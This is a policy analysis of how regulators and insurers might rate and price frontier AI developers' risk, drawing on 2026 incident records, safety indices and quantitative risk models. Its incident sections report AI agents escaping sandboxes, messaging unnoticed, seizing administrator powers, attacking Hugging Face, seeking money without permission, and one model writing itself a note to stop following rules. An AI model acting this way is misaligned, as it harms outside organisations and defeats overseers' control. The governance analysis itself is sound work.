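The index is designed for customers, so it rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, since a model that refused everything would be useless to a buyer. A regulator setting a levy would want the refusal rate for harmful requests on its own, because the combined score could rank models by risk in the wrong order. If refusals counted twice as much as harmless answers, a model that refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and answers 70 percent of harmless ones would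 score about 87. A model that refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and answers 95 percent of harmless ones would score about 92, although it complies with twice as many harmful requests.

Artificial Analysis also limits its first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves malicious use of software tools for later. Its refusal tests would not have detected the danger at OpenAI in July, because no user had asked the models to attack anyone.

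### The start of a loss record

The incidents of 2026 are the start of a loss record for frontier AI. But most of the information about them came from the companies whose premiums it would affect, and some of it came months late.

| What happened | When | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 30 July | Three months or more |
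| OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages unnoticed | From May | OpenAI staff, at a conference on 5 August | Two to three months |
| OpenAI's agents gained administrators' powers and caused an internal outage | 4 July | OpenAI staff, at the same conference | About a month |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, on 16 July, and OpenAI some days later | Days |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim noticed the attack and announced it. OpenAI's models had been loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found that its models had been escaping supposedly sealed environments since April. One Claude model had tried to access money without permission and had uploaded malicious code to a public software library. (Anadolu Agency gives the date of Anthropic's announcement.)

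The Center for AI Safety's account of the July outage also shows how a company can miss the significance of a small loss. OpenAI removed the agents' new powers, repaired the system and continued training. Within days the agents had built another message board, and they later reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. In most industries, a safety inspector would have treated the outage as a warning. To use such warnings in a rating, a regulator would need to hear about these incidents within days, including those that harmed nobody outside the company.

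The record is probably still incomplete. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that outside researchers found further incidents that they say OpenAI knew about but kept quiet. OpenAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment. Later in September, the company disclosed six episodes involving its research models. *AI Guardrails Are the New Black* (Hunter, 2026) describes two of them. One model wrote itself a note to stop following the rules, and another uploaded files to the internet so that it could later cite them as evidence.

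Even a complete list of incidents would not be enough to calculate an accident rate. Nuclear analysts divide accidents by reactor-years, but AI developers have not published a comparable figure for how much their agents run. Three break-ins in 1,000 tests would be far more alarming than three in a million, and an insurer who knows only the number of break-ins can't tell which rate is closer to the truth. It is also unclear what to count as one accident. According to NPR, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped from their test environments over several months and shared information while doing so. An insurer would probably treat those escapes as one connected loss, or a few, because the agents had the same developer and many of the same opportunities.

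The record so far contains little information about severity. The Center for AI Safety judges that these attacks did limited damage, and people who have studied them disagree about how close they came to something worse. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and notes that debunkers usually blame such episodes on poor programming or weak computer security.

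That disagreement matters a lot for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but less for rating a developer. Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether the cause was the model's training or a badly built test environment, and OpenAI was responsible for both. If careless security was the main cause, an incident record is more useful to a regulator, because it reflects something the developer could have done better.

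However, a charge based on disclosed incidents would penalise the developers that look hardest for them. Anthropic found its three breaches by checking old tests. If it hadn't checked, it would have had a cleaner record even though its models were just as dangerous. An AI regulator would need something like Michigan's fuel-tank inspections, such as the power to examine developers' logs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raises the company's assessment of alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cites the incident disclosures among the reasons. Insurers use loss records in the same way, although nobody outside Anthropic can say how much the probability differs between the two ratings. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also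 cites an incident, the Hugging Face attack, as one of two developments that made stronger containment more urgent.

### Security and governance

The incidents are also some of the best public evidence on developers' security. A developer can't publish full details of how it protects its models without helping thieves, and outsiders can't test those protections by trying to steal a model. OpenAI says it has since strengthened the isolation of its training systems, their network controls and its monitoring. It also believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. That is plausible, but the claim is based on OpenAI's own retrospective tests, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were running without those safeguards.

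Governance is easier to study because much of it is documented. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, including their rules for whistleblowers and who has authority over safety decisions. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisers. The Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. A bank examiner would ask similar questions when grading management for a CAMELS rating.

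But a company can change a written policy just when it starts to constrain them. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached danger limits. A levy that gave a discount for such a pledge would have had to withdraw the discount from all four. Outsiders can most easily check whether a developer has published what the law requires. According to the Center for AI Safety, a watchdog group called The Midas Project argues that SpaceXAI may have broken Californian law by releasing Grok 4.5 without a transparency report. Such a failure is clear-cut, but it is only indirect evidence of how dangerous the model is.

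### Do published ratings agree?

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit founded by two former OpenAI employees, graded five developers on six practices, including how they contain and monitor their models and how much outside review they allow. La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta* reports the results. The table compares these grades with the last two summer editions of the index, including *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). The institute's scores run from 0 to 4.3.

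| Developer | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Guidelight, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) | D+ |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) | F |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | D (1.23) | F (0.65) | D− |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F (0.62) | D− (0.88) | Not rated |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) | Not rated |

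Both organisations rate Anthropic and OpenAI highest and Google next, though only Guidelight ties the top two. They disagree about which of the five developers is worst. The Future of Life Institute places Meta clearly above xAI, and Guidelight does the opposite. If a levy had a top rate for the lowest-rated developer, the choice of rater would decide whether Meta or xAI paid it.

Both organisations rely heavily on what developers publish, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Those four also ranked lowest of the nine companies. It is hard to tell how much of a low score reflects danger rather than missing information. Secretive companies may well be less safe, though, and treating silence as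 a bad sign would encourage disclosure.

The institute's ranking also depends on how much weight each of its seven reviewers chooses to give each area. Z.ai ranks above xAI overall but has the higher grade in only one of the six areas, current harms. xAI has the higher grade for risk assessment and for its safety framework, and the two have the same grade in the other three. A reviewer who cared mostly about catastrophes could reasonably have ranked xAI above Z.ai.

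Neither rating has predicted losses so far. The developers with the highest grades, Anthropic and OpenAI, are also the ones whose models are known to have broken into other organisations in 2026. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before those incidents became public, so its summer grades could not reflect them. Guidelight published its grades afterwards and still ranked the two companies joint first. The graders may be right. The leading developers run more capable agents and have disclosed more about them, and a less careful developer might have had a worse year with the same models. But the FDIC could show that its lower-rated banks failed more often, and nobody can yet show anything similar for AI developers.

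Developers rank differently again when testers assess models instead of companies. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* on a December tracker from the security company Gray Swan that compares how models behave as agents. Open-weight models did worst overall, but the ranking of developers depended on the hazard. Meta came last in Guidelight's ratings in August, but a model it had released the month before scored best on the Center for AI Safety's benchmark of political manipulation.

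## Are those measurements good enough to set a price?

Today's measurements might let a regulator divide a fixed bill among frontier developers, because that requires only relative risk, such as one developer being three times as dangerous as another. They are nowhere near good enough to charge each developer for the full harm it is expected to cause, which requires an absolute probability of harm, such as 1 in 1,000 a year.

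Suppose a developer could cause a loss of $100 billion.

| Yearly probability | Expected loss, and so the fair yearly charge |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion |

Nobody currently knows which row is right, and averaging the rows doesn't help much. The ordinary average of the three charges is $370 million, nearly all from the highest estimate. The geometric mean, which treats every tenfold step as equal, is $100 million. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes how a regulator can instead use the top of the range, deliberately overstating the risk, or the bottom, to spare firms unnecessary requirements. With a range this wide, that choice would affect the charge more than anything the regulator had measured about the developer.

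Now suppose the regulator must raise $100 million from two developers of the same size, and knows only that one is between 1.5 and 6 times as risky as the other. A developer that is *k* times as risky should pay *k/(k + 1)* of the total, so the riskier one owes between $60 million and $86 million. Its relative risk is uncertain by a factor of 4, but its bill is uncertain by a factor of only 1.4. The safer developer owes between $14 million and $40 million, which is a proportionally wider range but still narrow compared with the ranges in the table.

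Relative risk is easier to estimate because many of the unknowns apply to every developer. The number of people who want to build a biological weapon and how well hospitals would cope with one affect every developer's absolute risk, but they cancel out when one developer's risk is divided by another's. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about safety measures in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They consider it a good sign when two risk models rank the measures in the same order, even if the models disagree widely about yearly damage.

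Absolute risk doesn't cancel out when developers are dangerous in different ways. Suppose developer A poses three times as much misuse risk as B, while B poses three times as much risk of losing control of a model. If misuse is ten times as big a danger as loss of control, A is about 2.4 times as risky as B, and if loss of control is ten times as big, the ratio is reversed. The regulator therefore has to estimate absolute risk at least well enough to say which danger matters more.

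Dividing a fixed sum also makes the reward for reducing risk arbitrary, because it depends on the developers' relative risk and not on how much harm they are expected to cause. If one developer is three times as risky as the other, it pays $75 million of a $100 million total. Halving its risk would cut its bill to $60 million. It would save the same $15 million if the two developers' combined expected harm were $10 million a year, where the improvement prevents less than $4 million of harm, or $1 billion, where it prevents $375 million. The other developer would pay $15 million more even though its own risk hadn't changed, and if both halved their risk, neither would save anything.

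### What the ratings rest on

| Field | Losses on record | What else the raters use | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Hundreds of failures | Accounts and examiners' grades | A good ranking, and rough probabilities for small banks |
| US reactors | One partial meltdown | Engineering models, inspections and near misses | Rough probabilities, with past estimates up to 50 times apart |
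| Frontier AI | No catastrophe, and a few known break-ins | Capability tests, published policies and expert opinion | At best a rough ranking |

Reactor engineers have almost as few disasters to count as AI researchers do, but they can break a disaster down into smaller failures. They use a fault tree to trace a damaged core back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and an event tree to trace what could follow from a first failure, such as a loss of coolant. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, so they can calculate the probability of an accident that has never happened.

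This works only if the engineers can list the ways a plant might fail. Jackson and colleagues say that frontier AI does not meet that condition, because the systems have general abilities and operate in open-ended settings. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can fully list the possible events, let alone know their probabilities. Any event missing from the list adds nothing to the estimated risk. Critics of the 1975 reactor study made the same objection, so the difference between reactors and AI is one of degree, but a reactor's failures are easier to list because it has a fixed design and a single job.

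AI developers' own estimates aren't good enough to set a price either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' safety policies, finds little published detail on how they work out the probability and severity of harm. One of the frameworks it examines asks only for a "plausible" route to severe harm. That may be a sensible way to decide which dangers to watch, but a regulator needs a numerical probability to calculate an expected loss.

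### Models that put a number on AI risk

Researchers have begun to build quantitative models anyway. The most detailed come largely from SaferAI, a research group whose method Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For cyberattacks, the method multiplies four factors:

*yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

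Suppose 100 criminal groups each try a certain attack ten times a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The yearly damage is $100 million. If AI raised the number of groups, the attempts per group and the success rate by half each, and the damage per success by a fifth, these moderate increases would together quadruple the yearly damage to about $405 million.

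To apply the method, researchers choose a scenario and use threat reports and past cases to estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. They then ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on a hacking test. The experts give ranges, discuss their disagreements and estimate again, in what is called a Delphi study. Finally, a computer draws a random value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values together. It repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible damage instead of a single figure.

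*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the damage from nine attack scenarios. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage. The paper's Delphi study, with nine human experts, covered only one scenario. To extend the estimates to more scenarios, the researchers had language models stand in for experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

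The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, than about the chance of success, which can't exceed 100 percent. Their estimates also varied more as the test tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models. The language models tended to predict less damage than the humans did, and with more confidence. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage.

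Errors in the four factors can compound. Suppose experts know the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage to within a factor of three, and the chance of success to within a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 7.6 either way, so the top of the range is nearly 60 times the bottom. If all the errors point the same way, the factor is 54, and the top is almost 3,000 times the bottom. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

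Even accurate versions of these risk models would be hard to turn into a levy. They estimate the harm attackers could do with AI at a certain level of skill, not the harm one company is responsible for. Two developers whose AI models got the same score would get the same estimate, even if one blocked most harmful requests and the other let anyone download its model. A levy would need an extra step to credit safeguards, and the current evidence on safeguards is thin. The estimate also stops rising once an AI model can complete every task in the test.

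The totals are probably too low as well. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who warned that many current methods may give only a lower bound, because researchers can model only a fraction of possible scenarios. A charge based on a lower bound would be a defensible minimum, but it would undercharge every developer by an unknown amount.

The most serious problem is that nobody can check the estimates against actual losses, as flood insurers do, because there have been no AI catastrophes. Researchers can test whether a result changes when they vary each input, or whether different experts agree on which inputs matter most, but these tests show only whether a model is consistent, not whether it is correct. Murray and colleagues point out that for biological weapons, the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is weak, because twenty years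 without an attack would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a rate above about 15 percent a year. For a $100 billion loss, any annual charge up to about $15 billion would be consistent with that record.

Predictions about ordinary cybercrime are easier to check because it does measurable damage every year. If a model predicts that AI will multiply losses by ten and losses barely change, the model is wrong and its builders can find out why. They also have more data. Murray and colleagues cite an analysis that drew on more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI. A regulator could therefore probably put a rough price on common AI-assisted crime years before it could price a catastrophe.

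### Near misses instead of accidents

Nuclear engineers make up for the lack of accidents partly by studying precursors, events that got some of the way to core damage. If a backup pump fails, analysts use the plant's event tree to estimate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too. Ten such events in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, would imply one accident in 100,000 reactor-years.

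The AI break-ins of 2026 look like precursors, but nobody has a reliable event tree for what might have followed. If one analyst put the chance of the Hugging Face attack becoming a catastrophe at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 100,000, their estimated accident rates would differ by a factor of 10,000.

Near misses are more promising for comparing developers. What happens after a model escapes from a test environment depends largely on the outside world's defences, which are roughly the same whichever company built the model. So if the escaped models are about equally capable, a developer with three times as many escapes for the same amount of activity is about three times as risky, whatever the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe.

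Measuring the ratio of two developers' escape rates also takes a lot of escapes. If one developer had nine and another had three, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.75 to 17, so the developer with nine might be the safer one. With 90 and 30, the interval narrows to roughly 2 to 5, which is good enough to divide a bill between them. These intervals assume that each escape is a separate event, but many of the known ones were connected, so a list of 90 might contain only a handful of independent ones.

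The comparison also favours developers that don't look for incidents. If one developer detects 90 percent of its near misses, another detects 30 percent, and each reports nine, the first had ten and the second had thirty. Besides inspecting logs, regulators could plant test incidents and measure how many each company detects.

Existing records are poor. According to Jackson and colleagues, incident databases often omit which tools or abilities the AI used, and standard lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved. Estimates of the damage also differ widely between sources. Some of this should improve, because New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report critical safety incidents. But precursors are most useful when there are many of them, so a regulator would want reports of minor escapes as well as critical ones.

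The count also has to be divided by the right measure of use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that the probability of harm can be tiny for one interaction and large over a year. If each conversation had a 1 in a billion chance of causing serious harm, a developer with a billion conversations a year would have a 63 percent chance of causing it at least once. Comparing raw counts would penalise the busiest developer, while comparing rates per conversation would hide its total harm. A levy can use both by basing the developer's risk rating on its rate of harm per conversation and using its number of conversations as the exposure base.

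### What cyber insurers could not price

Cyber insurers have spent more than two decades trying to price something similar. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers largely failed to reward good security and that AI insurers will do no better. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to work out how to expand the cyber insurance market, hoping insurers would offer discounts for good security, much as fire insurers encourage sprinklers. Insurers instead came to rely on long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it forgot to switch it on for some old accounts.

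Because the answers revealed so little, most insurers based their prices on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent more on security paid about the same as before. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that such crude prices may keep insurers solvent, but they say companies learn from these prices that investing in safety won't lower their premiums.

Past claims were a poor guide too, because attackers changed their methods. Insurers failed to anticipate a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that insurers don't always learn which safeguards a hacked customer had in place. The lawyers whom insurers hire to oversee the investigation sometimes prefer not to record this information, in case the customer's opponents use it in court.

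Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that crude prices still do some good. A premium based on size rises as a company does more, so it discourages excessive activity even if it doesn't reflect how careful the company is. Insurers can also improve care without pricing it, by refusing to cover companies that lack certain safeguards. Cyber insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication, and some scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form. Trout adds that testers can attack a live AI system quite cheaply to check its resilience, which they couldn't do with a nuclear plant.

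Trout also notes that although the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums that year. But that ratio may leave out part of the cost. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* traces insurers' concern about "silent" cyber losses, which fall on policies that weren't written with cyberattacks in mind, to NotPetya. Cyber policies also exclude or limit many catastrophes, as Trout acknowledges. The results suggest that insurers can price ordinary cyber losses across thousands of customers, which is much easier than pricing a catastrophe at one of five developers.

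Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case on company-specific prices. Published ratings of AI developers differ on whether Meta or xAI is worse, and an insurer working from questionnaires would know little more. But some of the obstacles Schwarcz and Wolff describe come from competition. Brokers and customers press insurers to keep assessments light, and an insurer that refuses may lose the business. If a levy were compulsory and had a single collector, developers couldn't switch to a more lenient one. The lack of expertise and loss data would remain, and Schwarcz and Wolff say that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers.

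Trout is right that a crude charge can restrain activity, but only if it is large and based on the dangerous activity. Suppose an insurer offered $2 billion of cover at 10 percent of the limit, the highest rate Trout reports for much smaller policies. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue would pay $200 million, or 0.5 percent of its revenue, which would hardly slow it down. A premium based on revenue would also miss models that the company used only internally.

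Conditions of cover look like the most useful part of his reply. They work best when a precaution clearly helps and an inspector can check it, as with a second wall on a fuel tank. After this year's escapes, obvious conditions for AI developers include properly isolating test environments from the internet and keeping complete logs. Schwarcz and Wolff rightly object that experts agree on few such measures, so there would be few conditions at first. A condition also sets only a minimum. If a developer can meet it for $20 million, spending $30 million would not lower its premium, however much safer that would make its models.

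### Is a catastrophe insurable, and does it matter?

Insurers judge new risks against criteria that Baruch Berliner set out in 1982, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* condenses these into six. A levy meant only to deter doesn't have to meet most of them.

| Criterion | How an AI catastrophe fares | Does a purely deterrent levy need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Accidents do, deliberate misuse does not | No |
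| Someone can estimate probability and severity | Severity for some scenarios, probability hardly at all | Yes |
| Losses are independent | Doubtful, since developers may share weaknesses | No |
| The largest loss has a limit | Only if the policy or the law sets one | No |
| The premium is affordable | For small amounts of cover | No, if the charge is accurate |
| Cover does not encourage deliberate or careless harm | Doubtful, since insurers can't easily observe care | No, because the developer gets no cover |

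Frontier AI most clearly fails the one criterion that a deterrent levy must meet. A levy meant to compensate victims must meet almost all six, unless a government is prepared to make up for the ones it fails. That seems a good reason to keep deterrence and compensation separate. A regulator could require a modest amount of insurance for harms that insurers can assess, and discourage the rest with a separate charge that doesn't promise cover.

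### Losses that no fund could pay

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. The damages would exceed any plausible insurance policy and the developer's ability to pay, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether one million or ten million people died.

A levy can charge for that part of the harm because the developer pays before anything happens. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion. If the yearly probability were 1 in 100,000, the fair charge would be $100 million a year, which a large developer could afford. The money would be almost useless as a reserve, since the fund would need 100,000 years to save enough to cover the loss.

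A government has no way to learn from experience whether such a charge is right. The charge for a disaster of this size could be wrong by a factor of a thousand for decades without any sign of it, whereas an insurer that charges too little to cover car accidents finds out within a year or two, when the claims come in.

The charge also depends on whose losses the government counts. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that a catastrophic AI harm could cross borders and exceed what any single state could handle. If a country expected to suffer a tenth of the damage and counted only its own losses, it would set the charge at a tenth of the right level. The developer's home government might well ignore losses abroad, because foreign victims don't vote there.

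Governments can at least improve their estimates of severity. One method comes from the US programme that shares terrorism losses with insurers. Every year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them. This year's scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Modelled losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose running the same kind of exercise for AI.

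The exercise estimates how much a given disaster would cost, not how likely it is. If it narrowed the range of severity estimates from tenfold to twofold while the probability stayed uncertain by a factor of 100, the fair charge would still be uncertain by a factor of 200, down from 1,000. It would be more useful for setting the size of a bond or an insurance requirement, because neither needs a probability. It might also draw attention to disasters that nobody had considered. Trout finds that insurers have priced catastrophes reasonably well when they knew they were covering them, and badly when they didn't. For example, life insurers had planned for a pandemic before 2020, but the lockdowns surprised insurers of business interruption.

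### Risks that all developers share

Pooling makes losses more predictable only if members' losses are at least partly independent. With *n* equal members, and a correlation of *ρ* between the losses of any two, the volatility of the average loss, as a fraction of one member's, is:

*√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)*

If accidents are independent, pooling cuts volatility by about 90 percent for 95 reactors but by only 55 percent for five AI developers. If the correlation between developers is 0.3, the cut falls to 34 percent, and even an unlimited number of developers would not bring it above 45 percent. Pooling does not reduce volatility at all if the developers always fail together.

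AI developers use similar training methods and hire from the same small group of researchers, so a flaw in a common technique could affect all their models at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says insurers could absorb one very large AI loss but can't readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Trout accepts that pooling works badly for rare, severe losses but still wants insurers to cover them, mainly so that insurers will study the danger and insist on safeguards.

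Shared risk also weakens the case for charging developers very different amounts. Suppose two developers of equal size cause $100 million of expected harm a year between them, and $60 million of it comes from weaknesses common to both. They split that part equally, at $30 million each. If one developer causes three times as much of the remaining $40 million as the other, it owes $60 million in total and the other owes $40 million. A regulator that applied the three-to-one ratio to the whole sum would charge them $75 million and $25 million. Today's ratings compare developers with one another, so they contain almost no information about the size of the shared part.

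## Who could do the rating?

The nonprofits that grade AI developers today work mostly from published documents, and a low grade costs a developer nothing. A levy would need a rater that has much better access and can give a bad rating to a company with millions of dollars at stake. There are five main candidates.

| Rater | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | Whatever the law grants | Must hire it, mostly from industry | Strong towards developers, weaker towards politicians | Slow to set up, then continuous |
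| Commercial insurers | What the customer agrees to show | Thin | Their own money is at risk, but they need customers | Usually once a year |
| Industry mutual | Deep, if rivals will open their files | The best | Weak | None exists yet |
| Licensed auditors | What a contract or law provides | Good, but in a few small groups | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Weeks to months |
| Expert panel | Public information and what members already know | Broad | Good if few members work for developers | Once a year |

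A public supervisor is probably the best choice to set the rating, because it could compel developers to cooperate and would not depend on them for business. It would still have to get much of its evidence from the other possible raters, at least in its first few years.

### A supervisor with examiners

American bank examiners can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. An AI supervisor would need the same powers, with access to developers' logs, internal messages and unreleased models, and the right to run its own tests. It would also need penalties for misleading an examiner, and an appeals process for developers that dispute a rating.

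Staffing a rating body may be harder than drafting the law. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs comments on the team that METR has placed inside Anthropic and argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects a team of six to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's internal documents.

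If a supervisor put 20 examiners in each of five developers and kept another 50 at headquarters, it would need 150 staff. At $400,000 per person, including overheads, they would cost $60 million a year, or $12 million per developer. That is a realistic sum, since METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It would be harder to find 150 qualified people whom developers were not also trying to hire.

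Existing public bodies have only part of what they would need. The UK's AI Security Institute has strong technical staff, but it can test models only if developers agree. The EU's AI Office has more legal power. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models itself, including through access to source code, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. These powers are meant for enforcing the Act, but the evidence gathered under them could also support a rating.

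A rater without legal powers might miss many of a developer's safety incidents. In a California lawsuit, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that count is right, a rating based on the best-known incidents would have left out most of them.

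### Insurers are backing away

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI from upcoming policies in 2026. It cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of large insurers' requests for such exclusions. Most existing business policies don't mention AI, and insurers generally accept that these policies cover it, but that could change as customers renew.

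Some exclusions are broadly worded. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, has one for any loss "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that insurers are rejecting some threats but not all. Some insurers advertise cover for AI models that become less accurate over time, and others for false answers or faked videos. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, so it doesn't establish which claims they would pay.

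The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they also reflect how little insurers can observe. According to CSIS, the most fundamental problem is that insurers can't see which models a customer runs or whether its claimed safeguards exist. A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless customers alike, whereas a risk rating is meant to distinguish between them.

Insurance for frontier developers is scarce and expensive. CSIS puts the limit on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has total cover of about $300 million, and Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement out of its own funds. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies also exclude catastrophic risks such as warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

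| Type of cover | Typical yearly price, as a share of the limit | Cost of $300 million of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05 to 0.5% | $150,000 to $1.5 million |
| Errors by technology companies | 0.3 to 3% | $900,000 to $9 million |
| AI catastrophes | 6 to 10% | $18 million to $30 million |

The prices are Trout's. The last row is his estimate, and he expects that market to fail much above $500 million. He published the estimate in December 2025, before the break-ins of 2026, so insurers might well charge more now.

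Insurers have done better with narrow systems. Munich Re, for example, covers the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. The tool has one job, and the insurer can count its mistakes. An insider told Trout that if a mandate covered many companies and kinds of harm, an insurer might at best set up a working group on catastrophic AI risk, and at worst assign it to someone already busy.

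Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use performance test results in place of claims data. They note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, so an insurer would need to retest the models and adjust the price during the year. Insurers may also be too trusting. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported mature controls on autonomous agents.

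### A mutual would know the most

A mutual owned by the developers would have the easiest access to expertise, most of which is in the industry. Trout suggests that developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies have done for their own inspections. He also reports that most of the best-documented cases of insurers reducing harm involve mutuals, partly because members press one another to be careful.

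But frontier developers may not let a competitor's engineers in. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that even outside evaluators could take secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Companies that insist on such a rule are unlikely to accept inspectors on loan from a competitor. The mutual could hire permanent staff instead, but it would face the same recruitment problem as a public supervisor.

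A mutual would also depend heavily on each member. If five members paid equal premiums, expelling one for recklessness would cost the mutual a fifth of its income. A large developer could use that to bargain for a better rating.

An insurer's incentive to raise industry standards also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, courts in practice compare a company's care with what is normal in its industry. Trout points out that a single insurer covering the whole industry might therefore prefer to keep standards low, because better practice at one company would make the others easier to sue. Under strict liability, the insurer would have more reason to raise standards, because it would pay for accidents whatever the industry norm was.

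### Auditors and the laws that would use them

Licensed auditors outside government could supplement a supervisor's staff. CSIS recommends that governments license independent verification organisations and develop standards for them to audit against. Insurers could then rely on a verified report instead of a questionnaire.

The safety audits that Illinois's SB 315 requires could support a rating if they measure how well safeguards work. If auditors only check whether developers follow their own safety plans, a developer with a weak plan could pass as easily as one with a strong plan.

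California legislators proposed two other ways to use auditors. A 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. That would help remove bad auditors, but it would not give good ones access to developers. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against some injury lawsuits. This defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, so the attorney general would have to police the certifiers closely.

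### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same. These "embedded evaluators" are the closest thing yet to resident bank examiners, although they work by agreement with the companies they examine.

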